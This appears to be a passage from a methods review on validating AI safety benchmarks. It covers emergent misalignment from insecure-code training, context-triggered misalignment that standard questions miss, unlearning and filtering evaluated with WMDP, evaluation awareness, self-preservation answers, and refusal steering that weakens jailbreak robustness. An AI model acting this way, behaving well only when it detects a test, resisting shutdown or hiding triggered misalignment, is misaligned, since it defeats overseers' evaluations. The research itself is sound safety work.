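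The two traits can still influence each other. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the helpful-only and ordinary versions of GPT-4o became about equally misaligned when fine-tuned on incorrect answers. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward a small reasoning model for bad advice, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the version with safety training. Refusal training may offer some protection in the second case, even if refusal is not the same as good intentions.

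Researchers also disagree about what training on insecure code does to a model. Giordani argues that it erodes earlier alignment training rather than adding a new trait. He compared a Qwen model before alignment training, after it, and after further training on insecure code. The first and last versions gave similar, fairly high probabilities to an answer in which the model wishes to kill people who threaten it, while the aligned version gave that answer a much lower probability. This fits his view, but simple erosion should also have weakened refusal, and GPT-4o kept almost all of its refusal behavior. The helpful-only results also fit his view poorly, because that model had no refusal training to lose, though it had plenty of other training that could have eroded. For validation, the disagreement matters more for what to call the construct the benchmarks detected than for whether they detected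 anything.

Asking a model organism about itself does not reliably show whether fine-tuning added the intended trait. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model separately on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems, so self-report would have failed as a manipulation check for them.

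### How often the training works

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether emergent misalignment occurs in most models. Besides GPT-4o, they trained 12 open models from four families, with between 4 and 671 billion parameters, on both secure and insecure code. Every model completed the 240 sentences in the alignment benchmark three times, and a judge rated each completion from 0 to 10. Their measure was

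misalignment effect = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

so a positive number means that insecure code did more harm than secure code. They trained most models with two random seeds and counted the effect as consistent if it was statistically significant for both.

Only two of the 12 open models met this standard. The effects were 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest instruction-trained model in the set, and 1.0 and 1.2 points for Qwen3-235B. Three other models showed a significant effect with one seed. Across all 13 models, the correlation between model size and effect was 0.67, but Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a couple of very large models could account for this. GPT-4o's size is also an outside estimate.

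The control also changed their view of which models are vulnerable. Well-aligned models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Models that started out better aligned did deteriorate more after fine-tuning on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), which seems to support Giordani's erosion theory, but initial alignment did not predict the difference between the insecure and secure versions.

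Betley and colleagues' best-known results came from eight questions that they selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Misaligned answers were much rarer on their 48 pre-registered questions (6%, compared with 20% on the selected eight). The misalignment tends to appear late in training. In the cases where it occurred, models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before their alignment scores fell significantly below the control's, so stopping early usually avoided most of the measured harm. Requiring a significant difference is a fairly lenient standard, since a model can be slightly worse than its control without the difference being significant.

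Harmful training data doesn't guarantee a harmful trait, so if a benchmark fails to separate an organism from its control, the training may not have worked. One benchmark isn't enough to decide whether it did. TruthfulQA scores fell significantly in 13 combinations of model and seed, and alignment scores did in 7, but both fell in only 5. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, became less truthful without becoming more misaligned on the sentence completions. Truthfulness and the broader kind of alignment also seem to be partly separate.

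In a further experiment, training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned on the same benchmark. This method produces a model organism more reliably, but it is a weaker test of generality because the benchmark includes questions about human safety and harm, and a model could do worse on those by repeating what it had just learned.

### Traits that standard tests miss

A benchmark can fail to detect a trait because its questions never create the conditions in which the trait appears. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the usual open questions, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to write its answers as Python text, which resembled the training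 data, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

In another experiment, one-fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a few words were changed so that the user said they were bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. The standard questions therefore had essentially no sensitivity to this trait.

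Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code meant for educational purposes was significantly misaligned when the questions included cues from that training, so it was a weaker control than Betley and colleagues had thought. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still misbehave in response to coding cues after 10,000 such examples.

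A low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions therefore doesn't support the broader claim that a model is aligned. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) also reports giving a model an undesirable disposition without significantly degrading its capabilities or safety.

### Exposure to the benchmark's own content

Fine-tuning can also show how much a score rises when the construct hasn't changed. Contamination is the obvious case, and *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured its effect by controlling which answers a model saw in training. Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values to insert into a program. Only one value made the program pass every hidden test, and nothing in the task indicated which. A model that had never seen the answer therefore had a 25% chance of guessing it, however well it could program.

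Singh trained two versions of each model. Version A saw the answers to half the tasks and version B saw the answers to the other half, and their remaining training data was the same. Each task therefore had one version that had seen its answer and one that had not:

exposure effect = average over tasks of (score of the version that saw the answer − score of the version that did not)

Because both scores come from the same task, differences in difficulty cancel out. Both versions also had the same amount of fine-tuning, so its general effects should largely cancel too. The table gives the effects in percentage points for the original tasks, paraphrases, and tasks with the same structure but different names and data layouts.

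| Model and type of task | Original | Paraphrased | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All 12 effects were clearly above zero. The answers were arbitrary facts that no programming skill could supply, so the higher scores did not reflect greater programming ability. In the equation used earlier for coaching, exposure had made the items easier without raising the trait. Paraphrasing left the gains from exposure almost unchanged, so rewording a benchmark is a weak defence against contamination.

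The effect sizes probably don't carry over to real benchmarks. Singh repeated each training record 32 times, and real models can solve many items without having seen them, which leaves less to gain from exposure. The tasks also concern programming, not safety. Training a model to refuse particular requests is more complicated because it may also make the model refuse more often in general.

Singh's design could separate these effects. Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a model to refuse half of the 200 requests in a refusal benchmark and another copy to refuse the other half. The original model refuses 80% of the requests. The copies refuse 96% of the requests they saw in training and 88% of those they did not. Exposure to particular requests then accounts for 8 points of the 16-point increase. The other 8 points carry over to new requests and could reflect a stronger tendency to refuse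 harmful requests or more caution about all requests.

### How the training recipe affects the result

A benchmark that detects an artificial trait may not detect one that arises in ordinary development, partly because narrow training can damage a model in ways that make it unlike any model a company would release. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that researchers should check whether the trained model has the intended behaviour, has kept its general abilities, and still has natural-looking reasoning and internal activity. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured the behaviour, but none had fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation.

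Two model organisms can show a trait to the same degree and still differ greatly in other ways. In one pair, both models showed the intended behaviour 71% of the time, but one answered everyday questions normally while the other repeated itself. Wang, Bau and Wallace also retrained 80 published organisms that followed hidden decision rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of the original examples of desired answers. The retrained organisms did better on general knowledge and conversation, and their reasoning was more natural.

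These differences affected what researchers could learn from the organisms. One interpretability method, the logit lens, translates a model's internal activity into words. Across 19 organisms with harmless quirks, how well it revealed the quirk correlated at 0.76 with the organism's MMLU score, so the method would look better or worse depending on how much the training had damaged the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace studied interpretability tools rather than safety benchmarks, but benchmarks could have the same problem. A deception test might separate a damaged organism from its control because the organism could no longer follow the conversation, or miss a real tendency to deceive because the organism could no longer deceive well.

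Their remedy is to move the trained model part of the way back towards the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 1 the model has the full training, and at q = 0 it is the original. Values in between weaken the trained behaviour but bring the model's abilities closer to normal. Varying q could also help validate a benchmark, because a single training run then produces models with different strengths of a trait, and a researcher can compare the benchmark's results on them with those of an independent check.

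Researchers often add ordinary conversations to the training data to make organisms more natural. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against doing this routinely because in some cases it made the organisms worse at conversation and reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary examples can also confine a trait to contexts that resemble the harmful examples. An organism made more realistic this way may therefore pass a benchmark that would have detected the trait in a cruder organism.

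## Removing knowledge by unlearning or data filtering

If a benchmark measures hazardous knowledge, a model that loses this knowledge should score lower on it and about the same on unrelated tests. Researchers can try to remove the knowledge from a trained model by unlearning, or they can filter hazardous text out of the training data. The usual test case is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons or attacks but harmless in itself, so WMDP measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly.

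Across models, WMDP looks like another test of general capability. Ren and colleagues counted correct answers as unsafe, so its correlations with their capabilities score are negative, at −87.5% for biology, −86.0% for cybersecurity and −81.1% for chemistry. That score captures 70.8% of the variation in the twelve tests behind it, so a typical test correlates with it at about √0.708, or 84%. The biology questions therefore track general capability about as closely as the tests that define it.

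A valid test of hazardous knowledge would probably show the same correlation with general capability, because models learn hazardous facts in much the same way as harmless ones, and larger models learn more of both. Separating hazardous knowledge from capability requires models that know a lot in general but little that is hazardous. Ordinary training rarely produces such models, but unlearning and data filtering can, and adding them to a sample can change the correlation sharply. In a hypothetical sample, WMDP accuracy correlates 0.875 with capability, and the average model scores two standard deviations above chance. Adding an equally capable copy of each model, with every copy scoring exactly at chance, lowers the correlation to 0.36, although the questions are the same.

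### Lowering the score

Most unlearning methods train a model on a "forget set" of unwanted text and a "retain set" of ordinary text. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the usual objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is large while the model still handles the unwanted text as it did before. The retain loss is large if the model gets worse on ordinary text, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. RMU, the unlearning method published with the WMDP benchmark, scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text and keeps those on ordinary text close to their original values.

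In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar effect without any training. They sorted the unwanted text into topics and computed a steering vector for each. When a question resembles one of the topics, their method rotates the model's activations away from the matching vector. Otherwise the model runs unchanged. They tested the method on Zephyr-7B and compared their results with those that WMDP's makers had published for other methods. The last two columns below show the share of each above-chance score that was lost, taking chance as 25% on both tests.

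| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | WMDP-Cyber lost | MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.10 | 58.90 | | |
| Prompting | 44.00 | 58.00 | −5% | 3% |
| LLMU | 39.50 | 44.70 | 20% | 42% |
| SCRUB | 39.30 | 51.20 | 21% | 23% |
| SSD | 35.00 | 40.70 | 45% | 54% |
| RMU | 28.20 | 57.50 | 82% | 4% |
| Gated steering | 26.47 | 58.05 | 92% | 3% |

RMU and gated steering each removed most of the above-chance score on WMDP-Cyber and almost none of it on MMLU, which shows that the two scores do not measure the same thing. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD reduced general knowledge at least as much as hazardous knowledge. Results from these three methods alone could have suggested that the scores measure the same thing, but their failure to separate the two kinds of knowledge is more a limitation of the methods than of the benchmark.

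However, MMLU can hide a large loss in one subject because it covers 57, including computer security. If accuracy on a single subject fell from 60% to 25%, an equally weighted average would fall by only about 0.6 points, less than the 0.85 points lost under gated steering. The model could therefore have lost nearly all its knowledge of how to defend computers as well as how to attack them. A stricter test would separately report scores on the harmless subjects closest to the hazardous ones.

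### Suppression and removal

Gated steering brought WMDP-Cyber scores within 1.5 points of chance, but Turani and colleagues state that the knowledge stays in the model's parameters and that switching the steering off immediately restores the original model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the underlying information recoverable. Strict removal would produce a model statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data.

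Retraining is usually too expensive, so Xu and colleagues set out the empirical evidence needed to claim removal without it. The information's remaining influence must be below a limit on every route by which it could emerge, under every test condition, and at every later time tested. Performance on other material must also stay within limits, and researchers should set all the limits in advance. A single WMDP score tests only one route, choosing among four answers, under ordinary questioning and at one time.

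Further training is a more demanding test, and unlearned models generally fail it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards for open-weight models. Learning a subject from scratch takes far more training, so much of the knowledge had probably survived. The appropriate comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge and receives the same further training. If the unlearned model recovers much faster, it had retained some of the knowledge despite its low score.

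Whether this counts against WMDP depends on the construct. If the construct is knowledge that the model can use to answer questions, the lower score was accurate, because the model could no longer answer. If the construct also includes knowledge that modest effort can restore, the low score was misleading. The narrower construct may be enough for a model that people can reach only through a company's service, but a regulator assessing a downloadable model would need to know about the broader one.

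A model with a low score may still have the knowledge when it is tested. Gu and colleagues applied nine unlearning methods and tested the resulting models on WMDP's biology questions. Models trained to reply "I don't know" often refused open questions but could still pick many of the right answers from a list. The multiple-choice format exposed knowledge that the refusals had hidden. RMU did best overall, but its models sometimes made things up instead of admitting ignorance, including a false description of the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx.

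The researchers also added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Some models trained by gradient ascent, which pushes a model away from the correct answers, chose it very often. When the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California", some of these models still chose it at similar rates, and the preference nearly disappeared when the options were shuffled. These models had learned to favour a position in the list. On an ordinary four-option test, this preference would produce a score near chance regardless of how much knowledge the model retained.

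### What a model that never knew would score

The low score should therefore be compared with that of a model that never learned the material. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, made this comparison using invented personal records, which let them control exactly what each model had seen. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers of 5,000 fictional people, then tried to make it forget 1,000 of them. A reference model learned only the other 4,000. The table gives results for the 1,000 people to be forgotten, with general usefulness in the last column, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

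| Model | Recall in free text | Multiple choice | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Reference, never saw the records | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to treat unwanted answers as bad, cut free-text recall by a third but hardly affected the model's ability to recognise the right answer. Gradient ascent eliminated recall by destroying the model, which still recognised more than half the answers. A multiple-choice test can thus be more sensitive to leftover knowledge than a free-text test.

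The reference model scored 0.11, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The original Llama, which was trained on none of the records, scored 0.24. Training on the other 4,000 people seems to have made the reference model's guesses about the missing 1,000 worse than random. Chance is therefore only a rough guide to how a model that lacks the knowledge would score.

Unlearning can also push a score too low, below that of a model never trained on the material. Turani and colleagues report a test of forgetting real books in which a model retrained without the books scored 28.9 on questions about their content. All six unlearning methods brought the score down to 0.5 or less, which suggests that they disrupted how the model answers questions on the topic.

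### Filtering the training data

Filtering avoids some of these doubts, because knowledge a model never learned can't remain hidden in it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strong filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the weaker version, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering increased training computation by less than 1%.

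The unfiltered model was a well-matched control because it had the same design as the filtered models and trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored low on WMDP's biology questions, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They resisted further training on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

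In initial tests, filtering was only about as effective as the best of those later safeguards. Two models could therefore have similar WMDP scores even though one had never learned the material and the other would soon recover it. A developer could not tell them apart from a single WMDP score for each, but could by measuring the scores repeatedly during further training, because the rate at which a score rises again is evidence about what the model retained.

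Guessing strategies make all of these scores harder to interpret. A model may pick the right answer because the wrong options are implausible or differ in form. To address such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues prepared two alternative versions of the biology test. One was a subset of questions meant to resist shortcuts, and the other used a cloze format, in which a model completes a statement without listed options to compare.

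The effect could be large. If a fifth of the questions had a shortcut, a model that knew nothing relevant but used every shortcut would score

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%

The unfiltered model in this study scored about 50%, so only 10 of its 25 points above chance would reflect knowledge. More capable models may also be better at spotting implausible options, which would raise WMDP's correlation with capability. A fall to chance (25%) would then be suspicious, because a model that loses knowledge should still be able to use shortcuts. Some of the drop would have to come from disrupted reasoning about the topic.

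Filtering also has limits as an intervention. A keyword filter is bound to discard some harmless biology, so lower scores may partly reflect a broader loss of biology knowledge. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. WMDP measures what a model knows without assistance, so a low score is weak evidence of what a model can do when it can search the internet. Yu, Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap when they placed their fictional records in the prompt or a searchable store. Tests of the model's own memory correctly found nothing, but an agent built on Llama revealed the information in 22% to 86% of queries.

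### Whether the results carry over to other models

The WMDP-Cyber results above come from a single model, and K-Bench gives reason to doubt that they would be the same on others. It rates unlearning by how well a model forgets when it works as an agent, which can reason in several steps and call tools. The researchers search everything the agent produces for the secret, including its reasoning and the results of its tool calls, and compute

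K-Score = (1 − leakage) × (1 − change in leakage for people to be remembered) × (1 − added failures)

where added failures are the extra share of tasks that the agent can no longer complete properly. If a method reduces leakage to 0.2, changes the figure for the other people by 0.1 and adds failures on 10% of tasks, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. A method that stops leaks by breaking the agent scores close to zero.

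To find out what the K-Score depends on, Yu, Jiang and colleagues applied six methods to three models, with three random seeds for each combination. The choice of method explained 64% of the variance in scores, and the choice of model 9%. The interaction between method and model explained another 24% (95% interval 22% to 29%), so a method's advantage over the others depended considerably on the model. A different method ranked first on each model, but the full rankings were still fairly similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.94, so the methods that failed badly on one model tended to fail on the others.

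In a larger comparison of 20 published methods, RMU's effects varied widely between models. On Mistral 7B, it cut leakage substantially while preserving the correct answers about other people. On Llama 3.1 8B, it preserved only 64% of those answers and left the agent unable to complete most of its tasks. None of the 20 methods demonstrably removed the secret from any of the three models.

These percentages describe personal records and the K-Score, so they don't transfer directly to WMDP. They also depend on which methods the researchers included, since a few destructive methods can greatly increase the share due to method. Three models are too few to estimate the effect of the model well. Still, the results are a reason not to validate a benchmark with one method on one model, since the outcome may depend on that combination.

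### Does this validate WMDP?

The removal experiments show that WMDP measures more than general capability, because they cut its score to near chance while leaving MMLU almost unchanged. The filtering result is the stronger evidence, because the filtered model and its unfiltered control differed mainly in their training text, and because slow relearning suggests that the knowledge really was absent.

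It is harder to show that the removed knowledge is hazardous, because the experiments lack an independent manipulation check. Turani and colleagues used the fall in WMDP-Cyber scores to measure whether the hazardous knowledge had gone. O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's key terms from a collection of documents that WMDP's developers distribute for unlearning. Their result is good evidence that WMDP's biology score depends on the kind of material in that collection. WMDP's developers judged that this material would help someone cause harm, and they based both the documents and the questions on that judgement. Removing the material from a model doesn't test whether they were right.

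In a better experiment, specialists who had not seen WMDP would decide what to filter out. Other specialists would then grade the models' written answers on hazardous topics and on the closest harmless ones. If WMDP scores fell along with the grades on hazardous topics while the grades on harmless topics held steady, that would support WMDP as a measure of hazardous knowledge.

Until then, the case mainly shows that an intervention can move two scores apart and, more narrowly, that one of them depends on a particular body of text. A high WMDP score from an ordinary model is reasonable evidence, after allowing for guessing, that the model knows the material, but a low score from an unlearned model is much weaker evidence that it does not.

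## Cases where the two kinds of evidence disagree

Correlations across models and interventions on a single model can support opposite conclusions about the same pair of scores. For example, WMDP accuracy rises with general capability across models, but unlearning can lower it while leaving MMLU almost unchanged. The table gives the four possible combinations for a pair of tests and the explanations to consider. It counts a strong negative correlation as a correlation.

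| | Both scores respond to the same intervention | Only one score responds |
|---|---|---|
| **The scores correlate across models** | The tests measure the same construct, or share a method effect that the intervention also changes. | A confounder such as capability produces the correlation, or the intervention changed only the form of one test's answers. |
| **The scores do not correlate** | The models differ too little in the construct, other influences hide it, or the intervention changed several constructs at once. | The tests measure different constructs, or one of them is too noisy to show either relation. |

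Capability probably explains the WMDP case. Personas that change how a model describes itself but not how it behaves may be interventions that change only the form of the answers.

### Six measures of evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so evaluation awareness could distort almost any safety score. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured it in six ways on 37 open models. They tested, for instance, whether a model could tell transcripts of tests from real conversations, and whether it still could when the format gave no clue. They also tested how well a linear probe could distinguish the two from the model's activations, and how much the framing of a harmful request changed the model's compliance. Only one of the 15 correlations between the six measures was statistically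 significant. But adding a single steering vector to one model changed its results on three different tests.

Nayan and colleagues computed each correlation across 32 to 36 models, using one number per model for each measure. With 34 independent models, chance alone would often produce correlations up to about ±0.34, and a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about 40% of the time. The models they used are not all independent, since ten entries in one list of 35 are five Qwen3 models, each run with and without extended reasoning. The best model scored 0.622 on the format-controlled test, where guessing would score 0.5, so few models had much of the ability the test was meant to compare. The weak correlations are therefore poor evidence that the six measures have nothing in common.

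The only significant correlation was strong, at −0.79. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their compliance less when the framing changed. If models behaved differently because they recognised a test, one might have expected the opposite. Controlling for model size barely changed the correlation.

For the steering experiment, they added the vector at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with a random vector.

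| Result with steering towards "evaluation" | Learned vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Change in telling tests from real conversations | −0.123 | +0.009 |
| Change in compliance with 200 harmful requests | +7.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Score for telling tests from deployment on oversight questions (−0.05 without steering) | +0.945 | −0.235 |

The comparison favours the learned vector, but the vector's effect looked less specific when the researchers reversed the steering. The model's score for telling tests from real conversations fell from 0.676 without steering to 0.601 with the reversed learned vector and 0.608 with the reversed random one. Steering in either direction reduced general abilities only slightly, by at most 3 points on school mathematics and 1.6 on MMLU.

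The vector also seems to have changed how readily the model answers "evaluation", whereas the correlations compare how well models recognise tests. Without steering, the model called 78.7% of the test transcripts and 67.1% of the real conversations evaluations. Steering towards "evaluation" raised these figures to 85.2% and 82.8%, and steering away lowered them to 51.8% and 46.3%. Steering in either direction made the model worse at telling the two apart. Similarly, Nayan and colleagues report that the model was labelling every deployment prompt an evaluation when it scored 0.945 on the oversight questions, so that score is not evidence of excellent recognition. A researcher could shift this readiness in every model without learning why some models recognise tests better than others.

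*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar disagreement, using correlations across prompts within each model. The researchers measured how test-like a prompt looked in the model's activations, and a judge rated from 0 to 3 how clearly the answer showed awareness of being tested. In six models, the two measures never correlated above 0.19. But during generation, adding the direction from the activations raised the judge's average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the models they steered.

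A floor effect could explain much of this disagreement, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers were rated zero. If each answer counted separately, even a perfect relation would give a rank correlation of only about 0.41 in the model with the most nonzero ratings (6.1% of answers) and about 0.07 in the model with the fewest (0.17%). Steering produced the variation that the ordinary answers lacked, but it may also have introduced the topic of evaluation, since Heidari and colleagues built the direction from prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), which used a vector from similar prompts, reports occasional "hallucinations" of evaluation awareness as an artefact of steering.

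### Does awareness change safety scores?

Evaluation awareness is usually a confounder of a safety score rather than the construct being measured, so the validity test is reversed. If a benchmark measures a tendency to misbehave, changing only the model's belief about being tested should not change the score. A large change would mean the score depends partly on that belief.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such an experiment on a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Steering towards awareness lowered the model's rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing awareness left the rate nearly unchanged. The score is therefore sensitive to the intervention, but the results give no sign that awareness was hiding self-preservation in the unsteered model. Only 0.8% of the unsteered model's answers contained words that suggest awareness,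 so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

It is also unclear whether awareness caused the fall. Steering raised the share of answers with such words by only 4.4 points, to 5.2%. Even if all the additional answers had switched away from self-preservation, they would account for only about a quarter of the 16.8-point fall. The rest could come from awareness that the model did not express or from a direct effect of the vector. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises the possibility of a direct effect on refusal. A vector for awareness may overlap with the activations that control refusal, and would then change safety scores even if the model's beliefs did not affect them. The study located neurons involved in both awareness and refusal.

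Steering vectors for other traits can also change evaluation awareness. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering an open model with features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Testing only the scheming features would have suggested a special connection between scheming and awareness.

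Prompts and steering vectors may change compliance in opposite directions. Nayan and colleagues found that telling models that a grader would assess their responses lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2% across 35 models. Steering Llama towards "evaluation" raised compliance. Telling models that the situation was real also lowered compliance, to 12.2%, so they may have responded to any reminder that the request was serious. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* distinguishes awareness of a capability test from awareness of a safety test, and links the former to compliance. This makes sense, because a model that detects a test of its abilities has a reason to answer. The effect of raising "evaluation awareness" could therefore depend on which kind of awareness increases.

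*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model with a built-in marker, an output meant to reveal evaluation awareness that the model does not state. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. Steering vectors changed the marker less than prompts did. Such a marker could serve as an independent manipulation check, though one that responds to the word "evaluation" in a prompt may not respond to subtler signs of a test.

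### Refusal and over-refusal

Among the models that Desai and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But the researchers' comparison of individual answers seems to suggest that reducing over-refusal would not necessarily make a model more willing to help with harm. Using separate trait levels for refusal and over-refusal improved predictions by 0.062, which was more than for any other pair of concepts and three times the improvement within refusal benchmarks.

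However, the version with one trait level assumes that a higher level helps a model on both benchmarks, so it cannot represent an inverse relation. A single trait of general strictness could therefore produce the same improvement unless the researcher first reverses one set of scores. The inverse relation may also be partly a method effect. Three of the benchmarks contain both harmful and harmless requests, and the same judge scored the responses to both. If the judge mistakes apologies for refusals, a model's refusal score would rise and its over-refusal score would fall. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a finding that an apologetic opening alone can shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%.

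Steering appears to separate the two scores. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) applies five steering methods to four small models to make them answer harmless requests that look dangerous. The table gives results for the method designed most directly to preserve refusal of harmful requests. This method finds one direction for over-refusal and another for refusal of harmful requests, removes from the first whatever it shares with the second, and ablates what remains. Higher figures are better in every column. "Disguised" means the researchers added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safeguards.

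| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses to disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 7B | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3B | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2B | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

The last column of results shows that every method made every model less robust to jailbreaks. This makes it doubtful that over-refusal and refusal are separate traits and that the method changed only one of them, as a researcher would probably conclude from the first two columns alone. For the 8B Llama, Goyal and Daumé report a loss of 35% to 55% relative to the original rate. Safe responses fell by 19 to 30 percentage points from 55%.

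A single trait, caution, could explain most of this pattern. Suppose a model rates how harmful each request looks from 0 to 100 and refuses anything above 40. It rates openly harmful requests at 90, and both harmless requests that mention weapons and disguised harmful requests at 50. If the threshold rises to 60, the model still refuses the openly harmful requests but now answers the other two kinds. Its score on the harmless requests changes while its score on the openly harmful ones does not, even though the model has only become less cautious.

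Goyal and Daumé found that, in the Qwen model, disguised harmful requests produced activations much closer to those of harmless requests than openly harmful requests did, which fits this account. A vector that encourages the model to answer requests that look harmless will therefore also encourage it to answer well-disguised harmful ones. A higher threshold doesn't explain why safe responses to ordinary harmful requests rose in three of the models, but the researchers had included refusals of such requests when they built the vectors, which may explain the increase.

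The researchers also chose the steering strength and position to keep compliance with harmful requests low on validation examples, and the final test used requests from the same collection, so they had in effect tuned the method to preserve the safety score. That score was also near its ceiling, which can hide a change. In the 8B Llama, the fall from 97% to 94% was not statistically significant, but if real, it would mean that unsafe responses doubled from 3% to 6%.

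The two kinds of evidence agree much better when jailbreaks are included. In the 8B Llama, methods that reduced over-refusal more on requests like those used to build the vectors also tended to reduce robustness more (rank correlation 0.9 across five methods). Five methods is a very small sample, and the relation is weaker in the 3B Llama, but it resembles the trade-off across models. So far, steering has shown more clearly that the scores can be changed separately than that the traits can. An intervention that reduced over-refusal without reducing refusal of disguised requests, including disguises not used to tune it, would be stronger evidence that the traits are separable. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known jailbreaks may not protect a model against new ones.

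### The Brier score and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. In its simplest form, the model gives a confidence c that its answer is right, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

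Brier score = average of (c − y)²

The score has two parts. Take all the answers with the same confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are right. Then c − y = (c − a) + (a − y), and squaring gives

(c − y)² = (c − a)² + 2(c − a)(a − y) + (a − y)²

The average of y among these answers is a, so the middle term averages zero. The last term equals (1 − a)² for the share a that are right and a² for the share 1 − a that are wrong, which averages a(1 − a). Over all levels of confidence,

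Brier score = average of (c − a)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first part measures calibration, and its square root is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. The second part, refinement, is small when the answers at each level of confidence are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A very accurate model therefore usually has small refinement.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 99% sure. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident model scores well ahead of the calibrated one because it is more accurate.

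The Brier score works well as a measure of calibration on a single model if a method changes only the stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time but always gives 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.33, of which 0.09 comes from miscalibration. If a developer corrects its confidence to 60%, the score falls to 0.24, entirely because calibration improved.

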